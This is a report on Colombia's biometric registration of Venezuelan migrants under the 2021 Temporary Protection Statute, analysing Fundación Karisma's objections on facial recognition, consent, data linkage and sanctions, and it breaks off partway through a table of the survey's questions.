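# Fundación Karisma on the biometric registration of Venezuelan migrants in Colombia

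## How Colombia registers Venezuelan migrants

In 2021 Colombia offered Venezuelan migrants the right to live and work in the country until 2031. To qualify, each applicant had to enter a government register, answer a questionnaire about their social and economic situation, and give biometric data (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints or facial features, that distinguish one person from another). This report describes a dispute over these requirements.

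Fundación Karisma is a Colombian civil society organisation that works on digital rights. It sent the government its objections to the draft decree on 23 February 2021 (the "2021 comments"). In August 2023 it published *Biometría, datos personales y migración en Colombia* by Valdés and de Brigard (2023), a guide to the system for organisations that work with migrants (the "2023 guide"). Valdés and de Brigard accept that the state needs some data to improve migrants' lives, but they argue that people who urgently need legal status cannot in practice refuse to hand their data over. They also argue that better public policy does not require a biometric record of Venezuelans, especially not one more exhaustive than the state demands of its own citizens.

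### Why Colombia created the Statute

For most of its history Colombia sent more migrants abroad than it received, and Venezuela took in more of them than any other country. Valdés and de Brigard cite an estimate that over two million Colombians lived there in 2020. After 2015 the movement reversed as Venezuela's economy and politics broke down. In *Decreto 216 de 2021* (2021), Colombia's foreign ministry, the Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores, cited a 2018 policy paper's comparison with Turkey, which had received more than 3.1 million people over six years of the Syrian war, while the arrivals from Venezuela had come in little more than two years.

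The government first responded with short-term permits. In July 2017 it created the Permiso Especial de Permanencia (PEP), a special stay permit, and it opened new rounds for groups that met particular conditions. A registration drive between April and June 2018 reached more than 430,000 Venezuelans, of whom about 281,800 later obtained a PEP. By 31 January 2021 the authorities had granted 720,113 PEPs.

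That left many people out. Some never met the conditions of any round. Others held a PEP but did not get a visa before it expired, so the government extended one round after another. From September 2019 onwards, Venezuelans without legal status outnumbered those who had it. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR (2021), put the Venezuelan population at more than 1.7 million that August and the share without legal status at 56%. The PEP was also easy to forge because it had no security inks or machine-readable zone, and criminal groups sold fakes to migrants.

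The government responded by adopting the Temporary Protection Statute for Venezuelan Migrants (ETPV in Spanish, ETPMV in Karisma's texts; "the Statute") through Decree 216 on 1 March 2021. The Statute consists of a register, the Registro Único de Migrantes Venezolanos (RUMV), and a permit, the Permiso por Protección Temporal (PPT), which only people in the register can obtain. Migración Colombia, the national migration authority, runs both and also enforces migration law.

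The government explained in the decree's preamble why it wanted a register as well as a permit. It said it had overall totals for the migrant population but lacked the information to identify and describe the people in it, so it could neither design an integration policy nor plan for the cost of services. It also said that a secure identity document would benefit migrants and the public and private bodies that deal with them, and that legal status would give migrants access to work and public services and reduce their exposure to labour exploitation, violence and xenophobia. By favouring those who came in through official border posts, the government hoped to discourage irregular crossings, from which smugglers profited. UNHCR's *Estatuto Temporal de Protección en Colombia* (2021) quotes Filippo Grandi, then UN High Commissioner for Refugees, as adding that registration would extend COVID-19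 vaccination to more people.

Officials also made a security argument for the Statute, at least in explanatory material. An official summary, available from the state child-welfare institute, the ICBF, states that not knowing who is in the country is a security risk, and that leaving migrants without status makes it harder to identify and prosecute them. This is in slight tension with the 2023 guide, in which Valdés and de Brigard describe the security argument as more common among journalists, technology companies and academics than in official positions. The government promised in the decree itself that information in the register would not be used to punish people, but it left Migración Colombia to define the exceptions.

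### Who qualified and what the permit allows

The detailed rules are in Migración Colombia's *Resolución No. 0971 de 2021* (2021), issued on 28 April. Four groups of Venezuelans could apply:

- holders of a valid entry or stay permit, including the PEP;
- asylum applicants who held the safe-conduct that Colombia issues while it examines a claim;
- people who were in Colombia without legal status on 31 January 2021 and could prove it;
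- people who entered legally through an official border post between 29 May 2021 and 28 May 2023.

Someone who crossed the border without authorization in February 2021 or later was therefore not eligible. To receive the permit, applicants also needed a clean criminal record and no open migration investigation.

The permit is an identity document. Its holder may stay in Colombia, take any lawful job, join the health and pension systems, open a bank account, study, have foreign qualifications recognised, and leave and re-enter the country. Time spent on the permit counts towards a resident visa. Every permit expires on 30 May 2031, whatever its date of issue, unless the government extends the scheme.

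The permit does not make its holder a refugee or grant asylum. Under the decree, the government may end the Statute at any time, and an applicant who meets every requirement still has no guarantee of a permit. Migración Colombia, which keeps the migrants' data, can also end a holder's legal stay by cancelling the permit. It can do so if, for example, the holder spends more than 180 consecutive days abroad or the agency considers the holder's presence a risk to national security. The decree allows no administrative appeal against a cancellation.

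### The three stages of an application

The register opened on 5 May 2021, and its first stage was online pre-registration. Migrants created an account on Migración Colombia's website, entered their biographic details and address, and uploaded a photograph and an identity document, which could be an expired passport or a Venezuelan birth certificate. Those without legal status, such as people who had crossed the border without a passport stamp, also had to show that they were in Colombia before 31 January 2021. They could use a document from a public body or a registered company, or one signed by a Colombian citizen who gave an identity number and contact details. Applicants also declared that they intended to stay temporarily and authorised the collection of their biographic, demographic and biometric data. The agency planned to open assisted registration points from June 2021 for people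 who had no internet access or could not use the form.

The migrant then completed the characterisation survey, a compulsory questionnaire on topics such as health, education, training and integration. When she finished, the system emailed her a certificate of pre-registration. The certificate allowed her to proceed to the third stage, an appointment in person, but it was not an identity document or proof of legal status. The agency wrote to her three days before the appointment, and she lost the slot if she did not confirm it. At the appointment, staff took her biometric data using a system the agency had bought in 2020.

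Her application did not formally exist until then. Migración Colombia gave itself 90 calendar days to approve it, refuse it or ask for more documents. After approval, the agency was to email a digital permit within 30 days and have the plastic card ready in about 90. Everyone in the register must update their information every year, or sooner if something changes, and risks a penalty for failing to do so.

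The resolution requires migrants to complete pre-registration, the survey and the biometric appointment to continue with their application. *Estatuto Temporal de Protección para Migrantes Venezolanos*, a plain-language summary from the Universidad de los Andes, calls every phase indispensable. A person who filled in the forms but declined to give fingerprints got no permit.

Only children under seven are exempt from the biometric appointment. A parent or guardian completes the pre-registration and the survey for them, and the agency issues the permit. The pre-registration form still includes a photograph, which the agency classes as biometric data. According to a leaflet for families from the Universidad de los Andes, children must update their biometric data within 30 days of turning seven and again on reaching adulthood.

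### How biometric systems work

Valdés and de Brigard break the process into four steps. First, a sensor or camera captures a feature of the body, and an algorithm converts the image into a biometric template, a numerical representation of that fingerprint, face or iris. Second, the operator stores the template in a database with the person's name and usually much other information, such as a date of birth, nationality or address. Third, when the person later wants a service or reaches a checkpoint, a sensor captures the same feature again and the same algorithm produces a new "live" template. Fourth, the software compares the live template with what is in the database.

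That comparison can serve two purposes. Verification, or 1:1 comparison, checks whether people are who they say they are by comparing the live template with the single record stored under the name given, much as a phone does when its owner unlocks it with a thumb. Identification, or 1:N comparison, searches all the stored templates for a match to an unknown person, as the police might do with a fingerprint from a crime scene.

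Neither method is certain, because two captures of the same finger never produce identical templates. The software calculates how alike they are and declares a match above a threshold set by the operator. With a low threshold, the system will sometimes accept the wrong person (a false positive). With a high one, a slight change in the angle of a face or the position of a finger can make it reject the right person (a false negative). Searches of larger databases also produce more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Verification involves one comparison, so an impostor has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, but a search through two million records will return about two wrong matches on average. The same templates can serve for both tasks, so a migrant who gives a fingerprint to prove her identity at a counter has also supplied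 what an authority would need to search for her.

Any such system has more trouble recognising farm labourers, artisans and builders, because manual work wears down fingerprints, as do skin conditions such as dermatitis. Readers also often depend on a connection to a remote database, and when it fails nobody can prove their identity. Valdés and de Brigard write that this happened during Colombia's 2022 elections. They also stress that a template is usually linked to other personal data, so anyone who opens a record with a fingerprint can normally see the biographic information attached to it. In the register, that includes answers about family size and health.

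### The data protection rules

Colombia's general data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, governs the register, as Migración Colombia acknowledged in its resolution. The law gives stricter protection to sensitive data, meaning data that can lead to discrimination. This includes biometric data and information on health, ethnicity or sexual life.

Two of the law's principles recur throughout Karisma's criticism. Under the purpose principle, an organisation may process personal data only for a legitimate purpose that it has stated, and only as far as that purpose requires. In the decree, the government stated that the register's purposes were to inform public policy and to identify the Venezuelans who qualify for the Statute and want its protection. The freedom principle requires the person's prior, express and informed consent, unless the law provides otherwise. The government asked for consent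 but made it one of the conditions for entering the register, so a migrant who withheld it could not get the permit.

### Registrations, permits and closing dates

Venezuelans registered quickly, but permits were slow to arrive. By November 2021, about six months after the register opened, UNHCR counted 1.6 million completed online pre-registrations, 750,000 biometric registrations and 12,000 permits delivered. Just under half of those who had pre-registered had given their biometric data, and fewer than one in a hundred had received a permit. President Iván Duque had handed over the first permit only on 8 October. These early figures are a poor guide to the programme's eventual size. For comparison, Colombia's Venezuelan population was 2,815,611 in December 2024, according to the ICBF (2026).

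After the earlier delivery problem, more than 150,000 permits remained uncollected in September 2026. Solórzano (2026), in *Migración Colombia pide a venezolanos retirar 150 mil PPT pendientes*, gave 4 November as the deadline for claiming them. The agency planned to start destroying unclaimed permits after that date, according to Vanguardia's *Más de 150.000 PPT están sin reclamar* (2026).

The register has closed to adults. People without legal status had until 28 May 2022 to sign up, and holders of a PEP or an asylum applicant's safe-conduct had until 30 April 2023. Those who had entered legally during the two-year window could begin registering until 24 November 2023. Migración Colombia (2026) confirmed to a member of the public on 14 April 2026 that only three groups could still apply: minors enrolled in school, children in child-protection proceedings, and adolescents and young people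 in the juvenile justice system. Under the 2021 resolution, the register stays open to them until 30 May 2031. The agency told another enquirer that it had switched off the registration platform for Venezuelans over 18, and it repeated on 2 September 2026 that it was taking no new adult registrations.

*Migración Colombia anuncia tres vías de regularización para venezolanos* (Diaz, 2026) describes narrower options for adults who missed the deadlines. Parents and guardians of children whose permits date from before 31 December 2023 can apply for a separate stay permit until the end of 2026. Venezuelans who arrived before 4 December 2024 can seek a special visitor visa valid for up to two years. Having papers mattered more from August 2026, when President Abelardo de la Espriella ordered Migración Colombia and the police to run joint operations to find foreigners without legal status. The government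 then said it would not use migration status as grounds to deport permit holders or people in the process of regularising, according to Pulzo's *Gobierno aclara alcance de operativos migratorios en Colombia* (2026).

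## The biometric system bought in 2020 and Karisma's case against facial recognition

Migración Colombia bought its biometric system before the Statute existed. In November 2020, about four months before the government adopted Decree 216, the agency signed contract 106 with Bytte S.A.S., a Colombian identity-verification company. The contract was worth over 14 billion pesos, a little under US$4 million at the time. According to Karisma, the tender papers called for a system that could:

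- store face, fingerprint and iris records;
- take images from cameras at the border;
- search for a person from a video or a photograph;
- identify up to 30 people simultaneously;
- alert officers to unregistered people;
- show officers a person's records in a mobile app.

These specifications show what the agency wanted to be able to do, but they do not prove that Bytte delivered every function or that officers used it. They go well beyond what an office needs to issue permits. Handing a permit to the right person requires only verification, while searching a video for a face is identification, which works on people who have not applied for anything.

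The agency's mandate partly explains the breadth. Drawing on its July 2020 preparatory study for the tender, Valdés and de Brigard list its tasks as migration surveillance and control, contributing to national security, controlling the entry, stay and exit of Colombians and foreigners, and issuing documents.

### Whether the register includes iris scans

Accounts differ on whether the register collects iris scans. Privacy International's *Colombia and biometric tracking of Venezuelan migrants*, a summary of an article by Carolina Botero on Karisma's website, lists them among the data that migrants must provide. Descriptions of the appointment itself do not include them. The news agency EFE, reporting on a registration day for La Patria (2021), wrote that officials took a photograph and fingerprints. Valdés and de Brigard list a photograph, fingerprints and a signature, as does Migración Colombia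 in *Desafíos en Regularización y experiencias exitosas* (2025), a presentation on its own procedure.

None of this explicitly rules out iris capture, but the agency would have had little reason to leave it out of its outline of the enrolment steps. The agency most likely specified a system that could record irises but did not use that feature for the register.

### Why take faces as well as fingerprints?

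Karisma's main objection was to facial recognition, and it relied on two tests that lawyers commonly apply to intrusive measures. A measure is necessary if no less intrusive one would achieve the same aim, and proportionate if its benefit justifies the intrusion. Karisma argued in 2021 that ten fingerprints were already enough to establish identity elsewhere in Colombia. Valdés and de Brigard later asked why the state needs migrants' facial data if fingerprints guarantee identity more reliably.

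Some of Karisma's own examples support this point. Since 2016 the Colombian police have used a system called Appolo to check whether a person they stop has an outstanding arrest warrant. It compares a fingerprint, or the barcode on an identity card, with the civil registry's records. Migración Colombia also had fingerprint recognition for foreigners before it created the register.

A photograph printed on a permit raises fewer problems than facial recognition, since anyone inspecting the card needs a picture to compare with its holder. In a 2017 decision about a security company that photographed visitors, Colombia's data protection regulator, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), held that a photograph is not biometric data unless a biometric system extracts the person's distinguishing features from it. The necessity argument is therefore strongest against the facial template,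 which makes the photograph searchable. Migración Colombia's 2025 presentation lists "facial biometrics" at both the online stage and the appointment.

A camera can also capture a face at a distance without the person noticing, whereas a fingerprint check normally requires the person to put a finger on a reader. If the register held only fingerprints, officers could not use it to identify people in a video by their faces.

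Valdés and de Brigard report the agency's reasons for the system: faster and more secure procedures, more precise identification of Venezuelans, technological innovation and national security. These reasons apply to biometrics in general and do not explain why fingerprints would not be enough.

A better argument for collecting facial biometrics is that manual workers with worn fingerprints may need another way to prove their identity. The European Union had a similar problem with Eurodac, its fingerprint database of asylum seekers and some irregular migrants. Valdés and de Brigard describe proposals to add facial biometrics to it, because a face remains usable when someone has damaged their fingertips or refuses to give prints. This argument supports using faces as a fallback when fingerprints fail, but Colombia's register collects facial biometrics from every applicant who attends an appointment.

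### What a false match rate means in practice

Migración Colombia had authorised 2,141,703 permits by 31 March 2025, so the earlier example of a search through two million records is roughly the right size. At the assumed rate of one false match per million comparisons, each search would return two false candidates on average. That rate is not a measurement of Bytte's product.

If the person on camera is in the database and the software finds her, the officer sees an average of about three candidates, two of them wrong. If she is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false candidate is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. A camera that searched for 30 people at once would produce about 60 false candidates.

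The same error rate would undermine an alert for unregistered people. If the software raises the alert when it finds no match, it would miss about 86% of them because it would wrongly match them to someone else.

If the operator set a stricter threshold of one false match per billion comparisons, 30 simultaneous searches would produce 0.06 false candidates on average. But if that threshold made the software miss 2% of registered people, a camera that saw 10,000 permit holders would wrongly flag about 200 of them as unregistered. Colombian passers-by would also trigger the alert unless the software could recognise them from another database.

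Errors are spread unevenly. Valdés and de Brigard note that facial recognition often confuses twins, and sometimes parents with their children. Many families entered the register together, so it contains many relatives who look alike. An officer who accepts the system's first candidate as a match could confuse a permit holder with her sister.

### Errors by skin colour and sex

Karisma also warned in 2021 that facial recognition makes more mistakes with women and people with darker skin. Valdés and de Brigard say this is because developers, often in the global north, have trained their software mostly on images of white people, especially men.

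Independent tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms, published in 2019 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had already found such differences. False match rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They were generally higher for women than for men. With good-quality photographs, they were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. However, the gaps depended heavily on the software, and NIST detected none in some of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases.

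Karisma's general warning was therefore well founded at the time. In the illustration above, a group with ten times the assumed false match rate would face 20 false candidates per search instead of two. But only a test of Bytte's software on a comparable population could show how it performs on Venezuelans, and the 2019 results are too old to describe the accuracy of a system running in 2026.

### Do Colombians and other travellers face the same demands?

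Valdés and de Brigard's own examples weaken their claim that Venezuelans must give a more exhaustive biometric record than citizens, at least for the types of data collected. Passport applicants give ten fingerprints, a photograph and a signature, which is much the same as what Venezuelans give at their appointment for the register.

Colombian citizens are also subject to facial recognition. At the end of 2020 the civil registry signed a contract with the multinational IDEMIA for a digital version of the citizen's identity card, with a phone app that authenticates the holder by face. The contract also covered a platform that would let outside institutions, including private clients, check whether a face belongs to a given identity number. Valdés and de Brigard criticise the registry for introducing this without a democratic debate.

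However, the authorities planned to use the data in different ways. The registry's platform verifies identity by checking one face against an identity number the institution supplies. The system in Migración Colombia's tender could also start with an unknown face and search for a name. The register also links that face to the characterisation survey, which Karisma treated as a separate problem.

A closer comparison is BIOMIG, the agency's automated system for checking travellers at the border, which may use facial recognition or iris scans. In its undated privacy notice, *Aviso de privacidad*, Migración Colombia classifies these as sensitive data and states that providing them is therefore voluntary. Travellers who decline can use a non-automated channel without losing access to the service. The notice covers "travellers" without distinguishing by nationality, although Valdés and de Brigard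 describe BIOMIG as a system for Colombians.

Applicants for the permit had no equivalent choice, so the claim of unequal treatment is more convincing when applied to the freedom to refuse than to facial recognition itself.

### Children

Children over seven give the same biometric data as adults. In *Resolución 971 de 2021* (2021), Migración Colombia accepts that minors cannot commit migration offences, that their presence cannot count as a risk to the country, and that they bear no responsibility for false documents. It also exempts them from the requirement to have no criminal record. This removes much of the security argument for collecting and keeping their fingerprints and facial data.

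The child-protection argument for collecting biometrics applies mainly to children without documents or family, not to everyone over seven. The agency points out that unaccompanied and separated children are especially vulnerable to crime, and some children cannot produce any identity document. A biometric record could help officials recognise a child who reappears elsewhere under another name. However, the exemption for younger children suggests that the agency does not consider fingerprints necessary for a valid document.

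Children also cannot make the decision themselves, and if a child enrols at seven, the agency may hold her data for eleven years before she becomes an adult. The repeat appointment at adulthood also reflects a technical problem, because bodies change and an old template becomes a less reliable record of the person. Since the register closed to adults, these concerns have applied to nearly everyone who can still join it.

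International practice supports Karisma less here than it once did. When Valdés and de Brigard wrote in 2023, Eurodac took fingerprints from people over 14, twice Colombia's minimum age. A 2024 EU regulation lowered the age to six and added facial images.

### Two leaks and the problem of replacing a fingerprint

Karisma cited two data leaks as reasons for concern about security. One, discovered by Karisma's security laboratory, exposed information about more than 800,000 people through an appointment system. The other involved electronic visas and more than 550,000 records. Neither leak came from the register, so they are evidence of weak protection in related systems, not of a breach of migrants' biometric data.

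Migrants at workshops that Karisma held in Bogotá and Medellín in 2022 did report problems with the register itself. They said some people had to repeat the biometric appointment, sometimes more than once. They believed that the agency had lost the data and that officials were making excuses to avoid admitting it. A failed capture or a technical fault could also have made the repeat appointments necessary. If the participants were right, the agency failed to preserve the data, which is a separate problem from failing to keep it secret.

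A leak of biometric data is harder to repair than most others because people cannot change their fingerprints as they would a stolen password. A person may use the same finger to identify herself at a bank, a notary's office and a government counter. Valdés and de Brigard note that people have fooled some biometric systems with copied fingerprints or masks. A thief with a good enough copy could therefore threaten accounts unrelated to the leaked database, and the risk would continue after the permit expired.

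Karisma proposed that the agency keep encrypted templates derived from the original images. The agency would then not need to store the images themselves for everyday comparisons, and a stolen file would be unreadable without the key. Karisma also asked the agency to store biometric data in a separate database from names and survey answers. An intruder who entered only one database would then learn much less.

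Neither measure restrains an official with authorised access to both databases, but audits can reveal who searched for whom if the system logs each search. According to Valdés and de Brigard, the agency wanted a system that would encrypt images of fingerprints, photographs and signatures. Encryption would meet part of Karisma's request, but the plan suggests that the agency intended to keep the images as well as any templates.

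The last safeguard was a set of deadlines for deleting the data. The SIC has enforced limits on data retention against private companies, and in 2018 it penalised a gym for keeping the fingerprints of inactive members. It has no such power over Migración Colombia, because the Procuraduría, which supervises public officials, oversees how public bodies handle data. The 2021 resolution provides for destroying permits that have ended, but this does not remove the holders' biometric templates from a database.

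### Karisma's alternative

Karisma asked the government to collect only fingerprints and to offer an alternative that did not use biometrics. The two requests face different objections.

Fingerprints alone would give the agency most of what it needs to run the register. The agency accepts Venezuelan birth certificates, which don't show whether the adult presenting one is the person it names. Without biometrics, one person could apply under two names and the agency might not notice. A search of ten fingerprints can detect this, and adding facial recognition would help mainly with applicants whose prints are unreadable.

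The same problem makes a non-biometric route harder to design for adults. Officials would have to rely on interviews, witnesses or additional documents, which take time and may exclude people who left Venezuela with few papers. It would be easier for applicants with a valid passport, whose identity the agency could check without biometrics. A non-biometric route would also help people whom biometric systems cannot read, such as those with amputations or severe skin conditions.

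## Karisma's objections to the draft decree on consent and linked records, February 2021

The government published the draft decree on 8 February 2021 and accepted public comments until 23 February, the day Karisma submitted its own. Separately from its objection to facial recognition, Karisma objected to linking each migrant's identity to their answers about health, family and work. The register would have made that link even if fingerprints were the only biometric data it held.

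### Three tasks in one register

Karisma argued that the draft merged three tasks. Registration records that a person has applied, identification establishes who the person is, and characterisation describes a population, for example by counting children out of school or adults with a chronic illness. An official who plans clinics needs to know how many people with diabetes live in a city, but not their names. Karisma concluded that characterisation needs only anonymous, aggregated data.

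In the preamble to the final decree, the Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores treated all three as a single gap in its information.

Karisma saw linking applicants' identities to their sensitive data as a breach of the purpose principle. The agency does not need an applicant's medical history to issue a permit, and a ministry can design a health policy without knowing her name. Once the agency links the two sets of data, a leak or an improper search can expose sensitive information about a named person.

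The government stated both purposes openly, but this does not show that each purpose requires all the data. It had a more specific justification for linking some answers to names. In the 2021 resolution, Migración Colombia committed to using the pre-registration and the survey to give extra support to groups with special protection. It also promised earlier biometric appointments to children, pregnant women, people with disabilities and people with particular health needs, whom it could not identify from anonymous totals.

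That justifies a few questions, which applicants could answer voluntarily if they wanted priority, but not attaching a name to the whole survey. The government also wanted up-to-date information, and analysts can more easily see how migrants' lives change if they can connect each person's answers from year to year. They can do this with a code in place of the name, while another body keeps the list that matches codes to people.

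Law 1581 already allows the processing of sensitive data for statistical purposes if those responsible take steps to suppress people's identities. An anonymous survey would therefore have fitted the law better than a named one.

### Could migrants refuse?

On the freedom principle, Karisma argued that migrants who need legal status cannot refuse to authorise the collection of their data, so their consent is not free.

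The online form supports this point. Researchers at the Universidad de los Andes found that applicants had to declare their authorisation free and voluntary, but the only option on the screen was "I agree". Anyone who did not accept could not continue to the survey or book a biometric appointment.

Officials nevertheless described the process as voluntary. Migración Colombia called the authorisation "prior consent" in its resolution. The state child-welfare institute, ICBF (2021), wrote in a circular to its staff that the process arose from the migrant's consent and will to regularise her status.

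This is hard to reconcile with article 5 of the decree, which made the register compulsory for every Venezuelan in the four eligible groups. According to the Universidad de los Andes, those who missed the registration deadline could face sanction proceedings. Asylum applicants also had to register, even if they wanted to continue their asylum claims and did not want the permit.

Migrants also had to hand over their data before they knew whether they would get a permit, so an unsuccessful applicant would already have given her address, fingerprints and survey answers to the authority that enforces migration law.

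More than a million people completed the first stage in under 80 days, which shows that Venezuelans wanted legal status. It is weak evidence of whether they accepted the conditions on their data, because the agency did not offer adults a permit without those conditions.

### Did the government need consent at all?

Karisma's consent argument has a weakness, because Law 1581 does not require authorisation when a public body needs information to carry out its legal functions. The Constitutional Court accepted this exemption in ruling C-748 of 2011, which reviewed the law before it came into force, but said the body must rely on a clear and specific function.

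The 2011 decree-law that created Migración Colombia gives it the function of keeping an identification register of foreigners and checking their migration status. The agency could probably rely on this to collect names and identity documents, and it has a reasonable case for collecting fingerprints. If so, it would not need consent for this part of the register, and the lack of free consent would not make that part unlawful.

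The survey is harder to fit within the exemption. Article 8 of Decree 216 sets five conditions for entering the register, and completing a survey is not one of them. Migración Colombia made the survey compulsory in its own resolution, citing the register's policy purpose. A duty to identify foreigners does not clearly include a power to question them about their health, even if, as the government could argue, the decree left the register's design to the agency. The Court's insistence on a specific function favours Karisma here.

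Where the exemption applies, the required authorisation does little more than notify the migrant that the agency is collecting her data. Otherwise, it is the main legal basis for the processing, and the lack of a real choice is a serious defect. The government would have been clearer if it had named a legal duty for each type of data and explained why it needed that data.

Withdrawing consent raises the same problem. Decree 1377 of 2013, which implements much of Law 1581, does not let people revoke their authorisation while they have a legal duty to remain in a database. The decree that created the register imposes such a duty on Venezuelans, so a migrant who ticks the box cannot easily withdraw her consent later.

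### Can a permit depend on sensitive data?

Another rule in Decree 1377 seems to settle the matter in Karisma's favour. An organisation that processes sensitive data must tell people that they do not have to authorise the processing, and it may not make any activity conditional on their supplying the data. Migración Colombia made the permit conditional on people supplying such data.

This rule might not bind the agency. It appears in an article about authorisation, so it may apply only where processing depends on consent. The government could also argue that Decree 216 is a later, more specific rule of the same rank.

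The agency undermined both arguments. It stated in its resolution that it would process the register's data under Law 1581 and Decree 1377, and it asked applicants for authorisation. Under Law 1581, which ranks above both decrees, an organisation that asks for authorisation must also explain that answers to questions about sensitive data are optional. The Universidad de los Andes researchers could not see how the agency was meeting this obligation.

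The ban on conditions is therefore a strong objection to compulsory questions about health or ethnicity, but a weaker one to fingerprints, because the agency can cite its separate duty to identify foreigners. A court could reasonably decide the fingerprint question either way.

In *Análisis jurídico del Estatuto Temporal de Protección a los Migrantes Venezolanos*, Rodríguez Fernández and Pereira Ortega go further, arguing that the law generally prohibits the processing of sensitive data and that biographic and demographic information is enough to identify migrants. But the law has exceptions, and biographic details alone do not solve the earlier problem of applicants whose only document is a birth certificate.

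### The state's need to identify applicants

One can reply to Karisma that any state must identify the people it gives legal status. Colombia had to check that applicants met the conditions, such as not having already obtained asylum elsewhere, and had to prevent duplicate applications and forged permits.

This reply is convincing for the identity record and for having Migración Colombia hold it, since the agency decides who gets a permit. Karisma's broadest claim is that people's need for legal status invalidates their consent. Even if that is true, it is not enough to show that the state should stop collecting their names or fingerprints.

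But establishing an applicant's identity doesn't require knowing her health or household circumstances. The reply therefore doesn't refute the case for separating the survey or the objection to penalties for failing to update it.

### Sanctions

Karisma also objected to Migración Colombia being in charge, because the agency can punish and expel the people whose data it holds. The regional directors who may have to organise biometric registration can also impose fines, cancel permits and order expulsions.

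Draft article 6 barred the use of register data for punishment but let Migración Colombia set the exceptions. Karisma argued that this left room for sanctions based on what migrants disclosed, such as an undeclared job mentioned in answer to a question meant for social policy. The government added to the concern in the decree's preamble, citing a 2002 Constitutional Court ruling to argue that due-process guarantees apply less strictly to administrative penalties than to criminal ones.

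The government kept the clause in the final decree. Migración Colombia then defined the exceptions in its resolution more narrowly than Karisma had feared. It may open sanction proceedings when information in the register relates to:

- apparently false information or documents;
- information or documents that mislead the agency;
- a failure to answer its requests about the information supplied.

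The government also reduced the risk for people who admitted to crossing the border illegally. If the agency had noted an irregular entry or stay before 31 January 2021 but had not opened proceedings, it could close the matter without a sanction. If proceedings were already open, the agency had to resolve them before issuing a permit, and the decree required it to apply the law proportionately and in the migrant's favour.

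These rules address much of the objection but leave gaps. The agency wrote the exceptions and could widen them with another resolution. The bar on punishment does not affect measures that other competent authorities impose. The agency can also cancel a permit on broad grounds, such as finding the holder's presence "inconvenient". The holder then has 30 days to leave the country. The decree does not expressly prohibit the agency from using survey answers to reach that decision.

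### Updating the register

Draft article 9 required everyone in the register to report any change in their information or face administrative penalties. Requiring people to report a new address is reasonable, since the migration authority needs to contact permit holders. Karisma's objection is stronger for the survey answers. If the duty covers all of them, a migrant who becomes ill or whose partner moves out must tell the authority or risk a penalty. It is also inconsistent to punish someone for not updating sensitive information that she should have been free to withhold.

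The government kept this duty in the final decree. The table compares the three texts.

| Subject | Draft decree | Decree 216 as adopted | Resolution 971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions (article 6) | No punitive use, except where Migración Colombia decides otherwise | Same rule, with minor wording changes | Limits the exceptions to false or misleading information and unanswered requests |
| Authorisation (article 8) | Applicants must authorise the collection of biographic, demographic and biometric data | Same requirement | Same requirement, now called "prior consent"; a separate article makes the survey compulsory |
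| Updating (article 9) | Applicants must report changes or face penalties | Same duty, with minor wording changes | Adds a yearly update |

### Did Colombia treat Venezuelans differently?

Karisma's last legal argument was that Colombia merged identification and characterisation only for Venezuelans. The government could reply that only Venezuelans could obtain the permit, which explains why it needed a special register for them but not why the register had to include a survey.

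Colombia does sometimes link citizens' names to their living conditions, as in Sisbén, the household survey that the state uses to direct social benefits. Karisma's claim is therefore too broad if it means that the state never keeps such records on Colombians. But the consequences of refusal differ, because a Colombian who refuses a Sisbén survey may miss out on benefits but keeps her right to live in the country, and the planning department that runs the system cannot expel her.

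The national census is a closer model for what Karisma wanted. Colombians must answer it, but under Law 79 of 1993 the statistics office may release the results only as numerical summaries that reveal nothing about individuals. Other authorities cannot obtain a person's answers for a judicial investigation. The government could have offered Venezuelans the same protection while still making the survey compulsory.

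The Universidad de los Andes researchers linked the issue to a wider concern about discrimination. They cited a 2020 report in which the UN Special Rapporteur on racism warned that governments often collect migrants' biometric data with little transparency about its use, and that such data lends itself to racial profiling. The warning was general and predated Colombia's register.

### What Karisma asked the government to do

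Karisma made four main requests: keep identity data and survey data in separate databases, give the survey to a different authority, publish an assessment of the system's impact on rights, and rule out sanctions based on survey answers.

The government could still have issued permits with separate databases, and putting a different authority in charge of the survey would have kept migration officials from searching both. The national disaster-risk agency, not Migración Colombia, had registered Venezuelan migrants in 2018, which shows that another body could do the work. But that registration was not anonymous, since the government later gave permits to people on the register.

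A public impact assessment would have forced the government to explain why it needed each type of data before collecting it. The Universidad de los Andes researchers found that, on data protection, the resolution only referred to existing law and the agency's own data policy, without setting out specific measures to explain to migrants what safeguards they had. The agency came closest to granting the fourth request. The resolution limited the grounds for sanctions but did not exempt survey answers, so a false answer could still lead to proceedings.

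### Other organisations and the official response

Dejusticia, a Colombian legal research organisation, made a similar argument about consent in its comments on the draft. Rodríguez Fernández and Pereira Ortega later repeated much of it, so their article adds little independent support. They also objected to denying permits to people under investigation, because this penalises them before anyone has found them responsible.

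The Universidad de los Andes researchers treated data protection as one concern among several. They called the Statute a fundamental advance and agreed that Colombia lacked reliable information about its Venezuelan population. They gave more space to the people the Statute left out, the agency's wide discretion and the weak protection for refugees. An adult with no identity document could not register at all, so her immediate problem was exclusion. These priorities are compatible with Karisma's, but a stricter identity check could help protect the register from fraud while shutting out more people without papers.

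The government received 296 comments on the draft decree. It accepted four in part, rejected the other 292 and adopted the decree on 1 March, six days after the consultation closed. The Universidad de los Andes researchers doubted that officials could have studied the comments properly in that time. Migración Colombia allowed five working days for comments on its draft resolution in March. It received 483 comments and accepted five in part.

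## What the register collected and how the data have been used, 2021 to 2026

Karisma sent its objections roughly ten weeks before the register opened. Applicants then had to complete a survey that asked for much of the sensitive information Karisma had warned about.

### What the survey asked

Migración Colombia's outline in *Desafíos en Regularización y experiencias exitosas* lists 90 questions in 13 modules. Of these questions, 23 cover education and work, 16 cover health, and another four cover pregnancy and breastfeeding. Valdés and de Brigard reconstructed the questionnaire's content from the agency's online tutorial and its January 2022 reply to an information request.

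| Subject | Examples of what applicants had to report |
|---|---|
| Identity | Gender identity, sexual orientation, ethnic group |
| Health | Chronic, infectious and sexually transmitted illnesses; access to medicines; pregnancy and prenatal check-ups; past COVID-19 infection |
| Family | Relatives still in Venezuela and whether they planned to leave; money sent to them and by what means |
| Living conditions | Nights without housing, trouble feeding children, food aid or subsidies received |
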